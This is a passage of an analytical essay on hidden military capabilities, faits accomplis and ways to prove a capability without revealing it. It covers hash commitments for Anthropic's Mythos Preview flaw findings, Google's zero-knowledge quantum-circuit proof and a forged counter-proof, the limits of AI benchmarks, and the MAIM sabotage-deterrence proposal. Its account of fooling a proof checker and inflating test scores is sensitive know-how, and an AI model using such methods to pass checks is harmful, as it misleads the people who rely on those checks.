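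The wars have also weakened the American side of the bargain. In May 2026, 30 Democratic members of Congress asked the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, for more openness about the arsenal. Their leader, Joaquin Castro, considers it dangerous for the United States to fight alongside Israel without knowing its "red line" for nuclear use. When Castro pressed him at a public hearing in June, Rubio conceded that "most of the world assesses that they do" have nuclear weapons. Almost everybody already believes the arsenal exists, but opacity still keeps Congress and the public from knowing when Israel might use it, which an ally needs to know when planning a joint war.

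## When does a state take what it wants instead of threatening?

Political scientists call it a fait accompli when a state seizes a limited gain at once, leaving the adversary to accept the loss or escalate to reverse it. An undeclared weapon can deter only if somebody suspects that it exists, but a seizure is brute force and requires no decision from the victim, so it can succeed with a capability that the victim has never heard of.

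A fait accompli also leaves the other side to start any fight, just as the American blockade of Cuba left it the next dangerous move. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand in small steps, quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". A threat would also have warned the victim, as The National Interest's *South China Sea* points out. A government that demands an island gives the owner time to send troops there.

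A hidden capability is worth most when a state takes what it wants instead of threatening. Suppose a state can shut down its neighbour's coastal radar, and the neighbour could repair the weakness within a week of learning about it. The capability is almost useless as a threat, but in an attack it only has to work once, and one night without radar may be enough to land an army.

The same reasoning may explain some of what states do in cyberspace. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the fait accompli describes most of their behaviour there better than coercion does, though imperfectly. A government that breaks into a rival's network to copy aircraft designs doesn't need the rival's consent, and announcing its method would only help the rival keep it out.

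### How often do states take rather than threaten?

In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 successful land grabs between 1918 and 2016, in which a state used its forces to seize territory from another. He found only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat made another state hand territory over. Altman concluded that scholars had relied too heavily on coercion to explain how states gain territory from their adversaries. His doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), described crises as contests in which one side looks for gains it can take unilaterally and the other tries to stop it.

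The totals count gains rather than attempts, so by themselves they don't show which method is more likely to work. They also leave out private threats, but closing the gap would take about a hundred territorial gains from such threats.

A more important limit is that land is unusually easy to take, because a state can occupy an island without its owner's help. When a state wants something that only the adversary can do, such as change its trade policy or its vote at the United Nations, it still has to threaten or persuade.

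Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied large territories. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) found that they now more often seize a small region and try to avoid war. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas, 2022) reports 65 limited seizures since 1945 in Altman's data, but only four attempts by one state to absorb another completely. Altman's 2026 book draws on 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*.

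Garrisons may deter land grabs, but Colas notes that states already keep troops in the places they value most. An attacker might instead avoid those places because the owner would fight for them even without a garrison.

### When does taking pay better than bargaining?

Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) uses a formal model to examine why a dissatisfied state sometimes seizes what it wants, even though it should be able to get the same thing by negotiating if both sides know what they would lose in a war. In the model, as described in Hastey's *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2020), a satisfied state holds something divisible, such as a territory, and a dissatisfied state wants part of it. The dissatisfied state can open negotiations or seize a portion, and the balance of power stays fixed.

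Van Jackson wrote in War on the Rocks in 2016 that Tarar traces the fait accompli to a commitment problem. Two states have a commitment problem when they can't settle on a deal that both prefer to fighting, because one can't trust the other to keep it. For example, a government that agrees to discuss an empty island could fortify it during the talks, and can't convincingly promise not to. The other side may then prefer to seize the island first. In Tarar's model, a state that expects to lose territory to a fait accompli may itself start a war to prevent it.

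In the earlier bargaining example, State A's chance of winning a war is 0.5 without its secret weapon and 0.8 with it, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose B holds the whole territory, worth 1, and A seizes part of it by surprise. B will accept the loss if the rest is worth at least as much as it expects to get from fighting. The largest seizure B will accept therefore equals its estimate of A's chance of winning plus 0.1.

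| Situation after the seizure | B's estimate of A's chance of winning | Largest seizure B will accept |
|---|---|---|
| A's weapon is still secret | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A reveals the weapon, and it still works | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The weapon no longer works, but A's troops have dug in | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If A seizes 0.8 of the land and keeps the weapon secret, B will fight, because it has only 0.2 left and thinks a war is worth 0.4. If A reveals the weapon, B sees that a war is worth only 0.1 and accepts the loss. So A can seize the land without revealing the weapon, but to keep this much of it without a war, A has to deter B by showing it why fighting would fail.

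The last row shows why even a capability that works only once can produce a lasting gain. A can't reuse the trick that got its troops ashore, but the troops are still there, and B can see them. Many faits accomplis depend on visible forces like these. According to another article in War on the Rocks, states hold seized land by stationing troops on it and militarising it, which is also a reason these disputes last so long.

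Very small seizures may not need any special capability. If a piece of land is worth 0.05 to B and B's losses from a war would be worth 0.1, it shouldn't fight for that piece alone, even if it is certain to win. But ten such pieces add up to half the territory, and A can use "salami tactics", taking them one at a time so that each seizure is too small to fight over. B can stop this only by persuading A that it will respond to the next seizure as if the whole territory were at stake.

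Hastey lets the balance of power change in his own model. Earlier models usually let a rising state accept concessions or go to war, but not seize something and hope to avoid war. Once he adds that option, any shift in power can lead a dissatisfied rising state to seize territory if the losses from doing so are small enough. Hastey applies this to China, which has imposed a series of faits accomplis in the South China Sea but held back in the East China Sea, where its opponent is Japan. Two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of those losses from the other differences between the two seas, so the comparison illustrates the model more than it tests it.

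### Crimea in 2014

Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine is the standard modern example. Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv on 21 February 2014 after months of protests, leaving a new and disorganised government. On 26 February the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops in western Russia. Before dawn the next day, armed men in uniforms without insignia, known as "little green men", took over Crimea's parliament. Over the following days they occupied airports and surrounded Ukrainian bases.

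On 4 March Putin told reporters that the men were local self-defence forces and that anybody could buy such uniforms in a shop. Crimea held a referendum under occupation on 16 March, and Putin signed a treaty annexing it two days later. He acknowledged only on 17 April, in a televised question-and-answer session, that Russian servicemen had stood behind the local forces.

According to Colas, Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and almost all of its navy, but suffered only one casualty. Michael Kofman observed in War on the Rocks in 2020 that this was an unusually large gain for a fait accompli.

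When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, it hid its plan and its soldiers' nationality, but not its military strength. It already had a naval base and thousands of troops there under an agreement with Ukraine, and the size of its army was well known. The disguise didn't fool many governments for long, but it probably gained Russia time, since Ukrainian commanders had to decide whether to shoot at people whom Moscow described as local residents. Crimea is therefore good evidence that hiding a plan helps, but much weaker evidence that hiding a weapon does.

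Disguised Russian soldiers took Crimea, but the threat that discouraged anyone from taking it back was public from the start. The exercise near Ukraine's border showed what might follow if Ukraine resisted, and on 1 March the upper house of Russia's parliament authorised Putin to use force in Ukraine. In a documentary broadcast a year later, Putin said that Russia had also moved coastal defence missiles to Crimea and deliberately placed them where they were visible from space.

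This deterred an immediate counterattack, but Ukraine never accepted the loss. The National Interest notes that a victim can wait for a better moment to respond. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine repeatedly attacked Russian ships and bases in Crimea.

### When the victim fights back

Argentina made the same kind of gamble in 1982 and lost. On 2 April its forces landed on the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentina also claimed. The troops had orders to avoid killing the roughly 70 Royal Marines defending the capital, because Argentina's military government expected Britain to protest and then negotiate. Instead, Britain began sending a naval task force three days later. Argentina surrendered on 14 June, after a war that killed about 900 people.

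Argentina succeeded in seizing the Falklands in April 1982, but it had not given Britain a convincing reason to let it keep them. It sent thousands more soldiers only after it was clear that the British were coming. Its most effective weapon was the French-made Exocet missile, which an Argentine aircraft used to cripple the destroyer *Sheffield* on 4 May. The British knew that Argentina had bought these missiles, but Argentine pilots had never fired one in battle. By the time the attack showed what the missile could do, the British task force had been at sea for almost a month, and a retreat would have humiliated the British government.

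An earlier demonstration might not have changed the outcome. Argentina's main mistake was misjudging British resolve, which a state can do however openly it displays its own weapons. Kofman argues that the interests at stake matter more than the military balance in such cases. The islands had little economic value, but the British government cared a great deal about not losing them to an invasion.

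Trouble at home can make a government more willing to take such a risk. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a thesis that includes the Falklands among its cases, finds that leaders who have poor information and face a high risk of overthrow attempt land grabs that are more likely to escalate. The Argentine government fitted this description. Its economy was failing, and there were large protests in Buenos Aires three days before the landing. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land rarely explains these seizures. People more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", often because military officers want to advance their careers. A seizure meant to impress an audience can't stay disguised for long, and its planners may have thought little about how to hold the land.

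A state that wants to deter a fait accompli also has to reveal the capability it is relying on. In November 1977, fearing Argentine action against the Falklands, Britain secretly sent a nuclear-powered submarine and two frigates to the South Atlantic. After the 1982 war, the official Franks inquiry found no evidence that Argentina had ever learned of them. No attack came in 1977, but if Argentina didn't know about the ships, they can't have deterred it.

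In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman recommends tripwires, small forces placed so that an attacker can't take the territory without fighting them. His model is the American garrison in West Berlin. The marines in the Falklands show that a small force doesn't always deter, especially if the attacker thinks it can capture them unharmed. Altman also warns that sending troops to disputed land can be a provocation, or even a fait accompli itself.

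## Can a capability be proved without disclosing how it works?

A state that wants to deter a land grab has to show what it would use to resist, but showing a clandestine capability can ruin it. Since the 1980s cryptographers have studied the similar problem of convincing a sceptic that a person knows something without revealing what it is. A state could borrow at least three of their tools. It could seal a document now and open it later, prove that a statement is true while hiding the reason, or produce the answer to a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Technology companies tried all three in 2026, with mixed results.

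### Sealing a document with a hash

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. A cryptographic commitment uses these properties in three steps.

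1. The owner writes a document, such as a report on a weakness in a rival's radar, and computes its hash.
2. The owner publishes the hash and keeps the document secret.
3. Later the owner publishes the document. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the earlier one. If they match, the owner already had exactly that document when the hash came out.

The document has to be hard to guess. If a general commits to the day of an attack by hashing the name of a weekday, the enemy can hash all seven names and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the document prevents this. An owner can also cheat by committing to many predictions and opening only the ones that come true, so a checker needs to see every hash, including those the owner never opens.

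On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99 percent were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. The post instead gave 15 hashes of reports and attack programs for targets including web browsers, operating systems, cryptography software and a phone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to publish the document behind each hash within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw.

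According to a footnote, a commitment proves nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Anyone can hash an empty file, so the hashes alone were weak evidence of what Anthropic had found. The promise to reveal the files was better evidence, because it committed the company to a disclosure that would be easy if its claims were true and embarrassing if they were false. But a document due in four months is little help to a rival that has to decide within two weeks.

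On 17 July the post still listed all 15 files as hashes. That did not necessarily break the promise, since the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the post was 20 August.

Anthropic has meanwhile opened many other commitments in a separate ledger. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reported that, as of 22 May, 1,596 flaws had been reported to software maintainers and 97 had been patched. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard showed 5,087 reported and 629 patched, and the ledger held 7,349 hashes.

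Some of the opened findings resemble the ones in the April post. One is a flaw in Amazon's virtual machine monitor, the program that separates customers on a shared server. Amazon's cloud business thanked Anthropic for reporting it (AWS, 2026). Others are in the FreeBSD operating system and a cryptography library. But neither Anthropic's ledger nor Amazon's notice connects these flaws to the April hashes. The ledger and the April post also use different versions of the hash function, so an outsider cannot match their entries by comparing hashes. The opened findings support Anthropic's general claim about the model, but they do not show that Anthropic kept its 15 specific promises.

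The ledger's rules guard against selective opening. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash, and marks withdrawn ones instead. Anybody can download an opened finding and check it against its hash. The dates are less reliable, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. A sceptical rival should date a finding only from the day somebody outside the company saw its hash.

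Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* examines the ledger about three weeks after it opened. Ten findings were still sealed past Anthropic's 90-day limit. In several other cases the fix seemed to be older than Anthropic's report, so somebody else had probably found the flaw too. An opened commitment therefore shows that its owner knew of a flaw, but not that nobody else did.

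It also does not show that a machine found the flaw, since a human expert could have written the same document. The number of findings that outsiders have confirmed is better evidence of the model's ability. Independent security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and judged 94 percent to be real. Faking that would take a very large team of human experts.

### Proving a statement and nothing else

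A zero-knowledge proof can show something about a secret without revealing it. Suppose state A claims it can tell two of state B's submarines apart from a thousand miles away. Each night for 20 nights, B privately tosses a coin to decide which of the two to send to sea, and each morning A says which one it was.

Cryptographers require three properties of such a procedure. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim will convince the checker. If A can tell the submarines apart, it gives the right answer every morning. Soundness means that a false claim will almost certainly fail. If A is guessing, it has a one in two chance of being right each time, and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Zero knowledge means that the checker learns only that the claim is true. B already knows which submarine it sent, so it could have written down A's correct answers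 itself.

B's notebook would not convince a third country, because A and B could have made up the results together. This limit suits a private revelation to one adversary. For proofs about computer files, the prover can replace the checker's coin tosses with numbers that it computes from a hash and cannot choose freely. A single published proof can then convince everybody. *Locus* (2026), a paper on computer hardware for these proofs, describes their usual aim as showing that a computation ran correctly without revealing its private inputs.

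The submarine test also has two weaknesses. First, B could cheat by switching off a pump on some nights. If A's answers then got worse, B would learn which noise A was listening for. A well-designed cryptographic proof withstands a checker who breaks the rules, but A has no way to enforce the rules aboard B's submarines. Second, even if B behaves honestly and the test hides A's method, B now knows that somebody can track its submarines, which may be enough for it to start working on quieter ones.

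### Google's hidden quantum circuits

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. Nobody has built one that large, but researchers can work out the list of operations it would have to perform, called a circuit, and estimate the memory and time it would need. They measure memory in logical qubits, which are units protected against errors, and time mainly in Toffoli gates, which are operations that take a lot of resources on quantum hardware.

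*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced on 31 March 2026 that Google had found circuits for this attack that need far fewer computing resources. The full paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), gives two versions. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. A machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of earlier estimates, could run either version in minutes.

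Google did not publish the circuits because they might have helped attackers. It also did not want to make the claim without evidence because, as Babbush and Neven point out, an unfounded estimate can itself damage confidence in a currency. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the improvement, had meant to publish it as usual. He recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that others questioned whether this was wise, and that a zero-knowledge proof was the compromise.

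The proof covers the step of the attack that takes the most computation, adding two points on the curve, which the attack repeats many times. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a blog post by the computer security company Trail of Bits, explains how the proof works. Google wrote a public program that takes a circuit, simulates it on 9,024 random inputs, stops if any answer is wrong, and counts the qubits and gates. It ran this program on its secret circuit inside a system that produces a proof of the result. Anybody could then verify that Google had a circuit that passed and stayed within the stated limits.

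A circuit can pass 9,024 tests and still fail on some inputs. A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would have about one chance in 8,000 of passing every test. Rare failures matter little here, because the attack still works despite them.

### A forged proof and a matching circuit

Two weeks later Trail of Bits published its own proof for the same step. It passed Google's checks and appeared to beat both of Google's circuits, but it was a forgery. The company had exploited mistakes in the public program that counted the resources a circuit used, and had not improved the quantum circuit itself. One mistake let a circuit perform Toffoli gates that the program didn't count, and another let it take shortcuts that are impossible on a quantum computer.

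The table gives the figures for one point addition. Those for André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, come from *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026).

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 |
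| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

The forged circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates. Google fixed the program, and the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims. The cryptography also worked, since the program did report zero gates, but that count was wrong. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust instead of removing it. A reader no longer has to rely on Google's physicists but does have to rely on its programmers. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the program with clear instructions. If a government kept its checking program secret, a rival would have no reason to trust the proof.

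Schrottenloher published his circuits on 1 June, about two months after Google's announcement. As the table shows, they need slightly more qubits than Google's but fewer gates. He derived them from earlier papers by Gidney's team, which described a way to multiply on a quantum computer using fewer resources. Gidney writes that the team knew this clue was in print and did not expect the secret to last the year. The published circuits were better than a proof for outsiders, who could check the qubit and gate counts themselves.

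Gidney no longer recommends the method, for three reasons. Announcing a secret draws attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could greatly increase the number of people working on the problem. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. And criminals and hostile governments learn from a proof exactly whom to threaten for the answer.

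Later events supported the first reason. Gidney says Google's paper led directly to an open competition, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), to reduce the resources the same circuit needs. By September, Long, Pender and colleagues had circuits from the competition with resource counts below the limits Google had given for its low-gate version, as they report in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026). They caution that the two teams counted resources differently, so the results can't be strictly compared.

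Gidney was thinking about scientific publication, where two months of secrecy achieves very little, but a crisis could be over in two months. A secret weapons laboratory would also publish fewer clues than Google did. Still, his first two reasons apply to any announcement that something is possible, and they matter most for capabilities that a rival can copy with ideas alone.

### Software flaws, warheads and AI test results

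A zero-knowledge proof can also deal with the problem of the empty file. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for proving that somebody knows how to make a particular program break a safety rule, without showing how. The team tested it on well-known flaws in old versions of widely used software. To keep the proofs practical, the tool reveals a little about which parts of the program run.

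Unlike a hash, such a proof has to name the flawed program. Naming it may give away a lot now that AI models can search for flaws cheaply. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000, and it found a serious 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen lesser findings. A rival who had a similar model and knew which program to search might find the hidden flaw within days.

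Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with physical objects. A treaty might require a state to dismantle some of its warheads. Inspectors would want to know that the objects being dismantled are real warheads, but the state would not let them see the design. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes comparing each object with a warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps one the inspectors have picked from a deployed missile.

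1. The host country works out how many neutrons would pass through a real warhead and reach each detector. It then secretly loads the detector with the number needed to bring the total to a fixed figure. If 300 neutrons would get through and the fixed figure is 1,000, it loads 700.
2. The inspectors watch as the host fires neutrons through the object and into the detectors.
3. If the object matches the real warhead, every detector ends up at about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank picture. If the object is a fake, some of the totals are wrong.

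The host might try to load the detectors so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the host must prepare two identical sets, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the real warhead and which on the object they are testing. A set loaded to suit the fake would give the wrong totals on the real warhead, so a host that prepared one false set would have only a 50 percent chance of escaping detection each time. Repeated tests would almost certainly expose it.

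The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Philippe and colleagues later tested the idea with real neutrons on arrangements of metal cubes, in *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2016). The method was designed for disarmament, but it shows that a state can prove a weapon is genuine while keeping its design secret. The hard part is agreeing on a first genuine warhead to compare the others against.

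For AI, the secret is usually the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the developer commits to the weights with a hash and then proves that this exact model got a certain score on a public test. The computation needed rises steeply with the size of the model. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. At that speed, a thousand runs would take about ten days, and the best models are much larger.

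In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl and colleagues (2025) used a faster method. They ran the test in a sealed-off part of a computer chip, which then produced a signed record of which model and which test it had run. The checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which a rival government may be unwilling to do.

Neither method shows that the test was good. A developer could train a model on the answers, and a checker who cannot see the weights would have trouble noticing. Partly for this reason, Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on flaws nobody had yet discovered, which the model could not have memorised.

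### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

For some problems, a correct answer is enough to prove the capability, without any special proof system. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while, but anybody can check in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. When the number is hundreds of digits long, finding the answer can be beyond any existing computer, but a computer can still check it in a fraction of a second. A correct answer shows that the solver could find it and reveals almost nothing about the method.

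Attacks on software can work the same way. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and wrote an attack that takes complete control of a server. The flaw was hard to find, since human experts had overlooked it all that time. But Anthropic has now described it publicly, so anyone with an unpatched copy of FreeBSD can test whether the attack works.

A working attack is an index in Jervis's sense, like the grandmaster's win at chess, and it reveals nothing about the model's weights or training. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that nobody helped the model after the first request. The attack also does not show how many attempts failed or how much computing power they used.

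A rival would also want to know what else the model can do. Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into computers came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Carlini and colleagues. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for that. A government that sees a model do one difficult thing therefore has some reason to suspect the model is good at others, but cannot tell which ones from that feat alone.

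A feat closer to the threat is more convincing, but the holder also loses more by revealing it. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that Claude also found an attack that recovers the secret key from a weakened version of a cipher in under an hour on a desktop computer. Somebody with an attack like that on a cipher in real use could prove it without publishing it. The checker would choose a key, encrypt some messages, and see whether the other side could work out the key. The checker would learn nothing about the method, but it would stop using the cipher. If switching ciphers is easy, even a perfect zero-knowledge demonstration would destroy the capability as thoroughly as publishing the attack.

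### Proof of a minimum

All of these methods can show that an owner has at least a certain ability, but none can show that it has no more. Google proved that it had a circuit with 1,175 qubits, but it could have had a more efficient one that it kept secret. Carlini and colleagues call the flaws they discuss "a lower bound". A developer can prove that one model scored 60 percent on a test while hiding another that scored 90. A proof of an upper limit would have to cover everything the owner has, and a checker cannot tell whether the owner has left something out.

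Making a threat often requires proving only part of an advantage. In the earlier bargaining example, A's secret weapon raised its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, but B would concede enough to prevent a war once it put that chance at 0.6. A could therefore avoid the war by proving only a third of its advantage and keep the rest secret in case the bargain failed.

A rival that sees proof of one hidden capability will wonder how many others the state has. Assuring the rival that there are no others is harder than proving the first, because the state cannot use the same methods. Warhead inspectors have the same difficulty. They can confirm that every object in front of them is a real warhead, but they would have to search the country to learn whether the state has kept others.

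A proof may also cover only part of what a state needs to do harm. Google proved that it had instructions for breaking a widely used kind of cryptography, but nobody has a computer that can follow them. And proving a capability gives no evidence of the resolve to use it. Anthropic published its 15 hashes while arranging for companies to repair the flaws, but a government that meant to exploit them could have published the same hashes.

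## Why is an AI lead hard for a rival government to verify?

An AI lead is the margin by which one state's best AI systems, released or not, outperform its rivals'. A state can prove that it has at least a certain ability, but its lead also depends on how capable its rivals' systems are.

Suppose state A proves that its best model scores at least 70 on a test that both sides trust. State B's public models score 50, but B also has a secret model that scores 60. B knows it is at least 10 points behind. A has seen only B's public models, so it thinks it leads by 20 and may demand more than B will concede. In practice, B would also struggle to confirm A's score.

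### Unreleased models and company claims

A country's best model may be available only inside the company that built it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Foreign governments could not try the model to check the announcement.

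A government that judges a rival by the models on sale will tend to underestimate it, like the state in the bargaining example that conceded too little because it did not know about a secret weapon. To allow for hidden models, the government has to guess how much better they are.

A rival government can't rely on developers' claims either, because companies attract customers and investors by seeming to be ahead. Customers can test a company's claims about a model once it is on sale, but not before. Claims about unreleased models matter most to a foreign government, and they are also the ones a company can exaggerate with the least risk of being caught. The company's own government, however, may want rivals to think its companies are behind, for example if it fears sabotage. A rival therefore can't correct for bias just by assuming that everything it hears is exaggerated.

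### How big is the gap?

Most published estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight model is Chinese, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the American lead.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open-weight model with the first public closed model that scored as well on a general index. By this measure, on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

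Other estimates are a little higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete, and cites an estimate of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. In cyber capabilities, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from a previous lag of six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps by two closed American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

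These figures are fairly consistent, but they measure only the gap between public models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The figures also leave out closed Chinese models and anything either government has built in secret.

If a state has a three-month lead and its rival's experts need two months to test the evidence and persuade their leaders, the leading state has about one month left to make a demand and get it met. The 135 days that Anthropic allowed itself to reveal the material behind its hashes is longer than the gap Raschka measured.

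A leader that keeps improving can stay three months ahead of a rival for years. In Raschka's data, several major open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out, which gives a rival some reason to expect the lead to continue. But the rival may soon match any particular ability the leader has shown it.

One company's lead can be even shorter. Gentic.news reports that the UK institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about level with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a set of expert hacking tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. Anthropic no longer led in this area, but the United States still did.

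### Tests that wear out

A rival could try to track the lead by giving every new model the same test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, because each benchmark, or standard test, distinguishes well only between models from a particular era. Earlier models fail almost every question, and later ones pass almost every question. If two states' models both score 100 percent, one may still be far better than the other.

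Answers to test questions also leak onto the internet, so a developer may train a model on them without meaning to. The choice of questions can greatly affect a score. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that the model of that name scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, but only 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen some of the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may have been harder.

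New secret questions reduce the leakage, but the rival then has to trust whoever wrote them.

### From a test score to an armed force

A high score in a hacking test does not show that an army could shut down a particular air defence network. The army would also need a way into the network, knowledge of unusual equipment, and people who could use the results at the right moment in a battle. Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that language models do best on software similar to what they were trained on, such as popular browsers and operating systems. They expect Mythos Preview to be weakest on systems such as industrial controls and older embedded software, unless an expert guides it. Military systems may be similarly difficult for it, but a government can't be sure that its rival lacks experts who could guide the model.

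The capability also belongs to a company, whose government may not be able to use it. By August 2026 the US government had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and the company was fighting the ban in court, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. A foreign government could therefore believe everything Anthropic said about its model and still doubt that American forces had access to it.

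But the same article says that in June Washington cut off all foreign access to Mythos. A government that can decide who may use a model might also be able to take it over in an emergency. So a rival has to judge the company's relationship with the state as well as the model, and that relationship can change faster than either side's technology.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Verification is also a problem for states that want to stop a rival from getting too far ahead. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google), and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if both would be destroyed.

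The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. A state that had it alone might be able to dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore watch for any attempt to build it and would sabotage the project, escalating from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, each should be deterred from trying.

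A rival's threat to sabotage an AI project is mostly deterrence by denial, since it leads the builder to expect the project to fail. To make the threat credible, the rival has to show that it could carry out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that advanced data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, so a threat to bomb one needs no secret weapon. But a cyberattack that quietly spoils a model's training is a clandestine capability, because the developer could fix the weakness if it learned the method.

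Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't see each other's progress well enough for this to work. He gives four reasons:

- Chips, computing power and data centres, the easiest things to watch, are unreliable guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that it had built relatively cheaply.
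- A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to respond.
- The work is spread over many companies and sites, including at least a dozen laboratories in the United States.
- Spying on a rival's progress can itself cause a crisis, especially since a spy who can measure progress may also be able to steal the technology.

Poor observation can cause both false alarms and missed advances. A state might mistake a large chip purchase for a bid for superintelligence when the buyer was only expanding its cloud services, or it might miss a new design that needs few chips.

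Suppose 5 percent of a rival's large AI projects are real bids for superintelligence. A warning sign appears in 90 percent of those and in 20 percent of the others. When the sign appears, the chance that the project is a real bid is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.19.

About four out of five alarms are then false. But if missing a real bid would be ten times as bad as attacking a harmless project, the state does better to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 1 in 11. After an alarm the chance is about 1 in 5, so the state would attack even though the project is probably harmless.

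Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. To reduce the danger, they propose that governments discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, escalate in steps, and develop ways to inspect each other's data centres. They also expect the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give rivals time to act.

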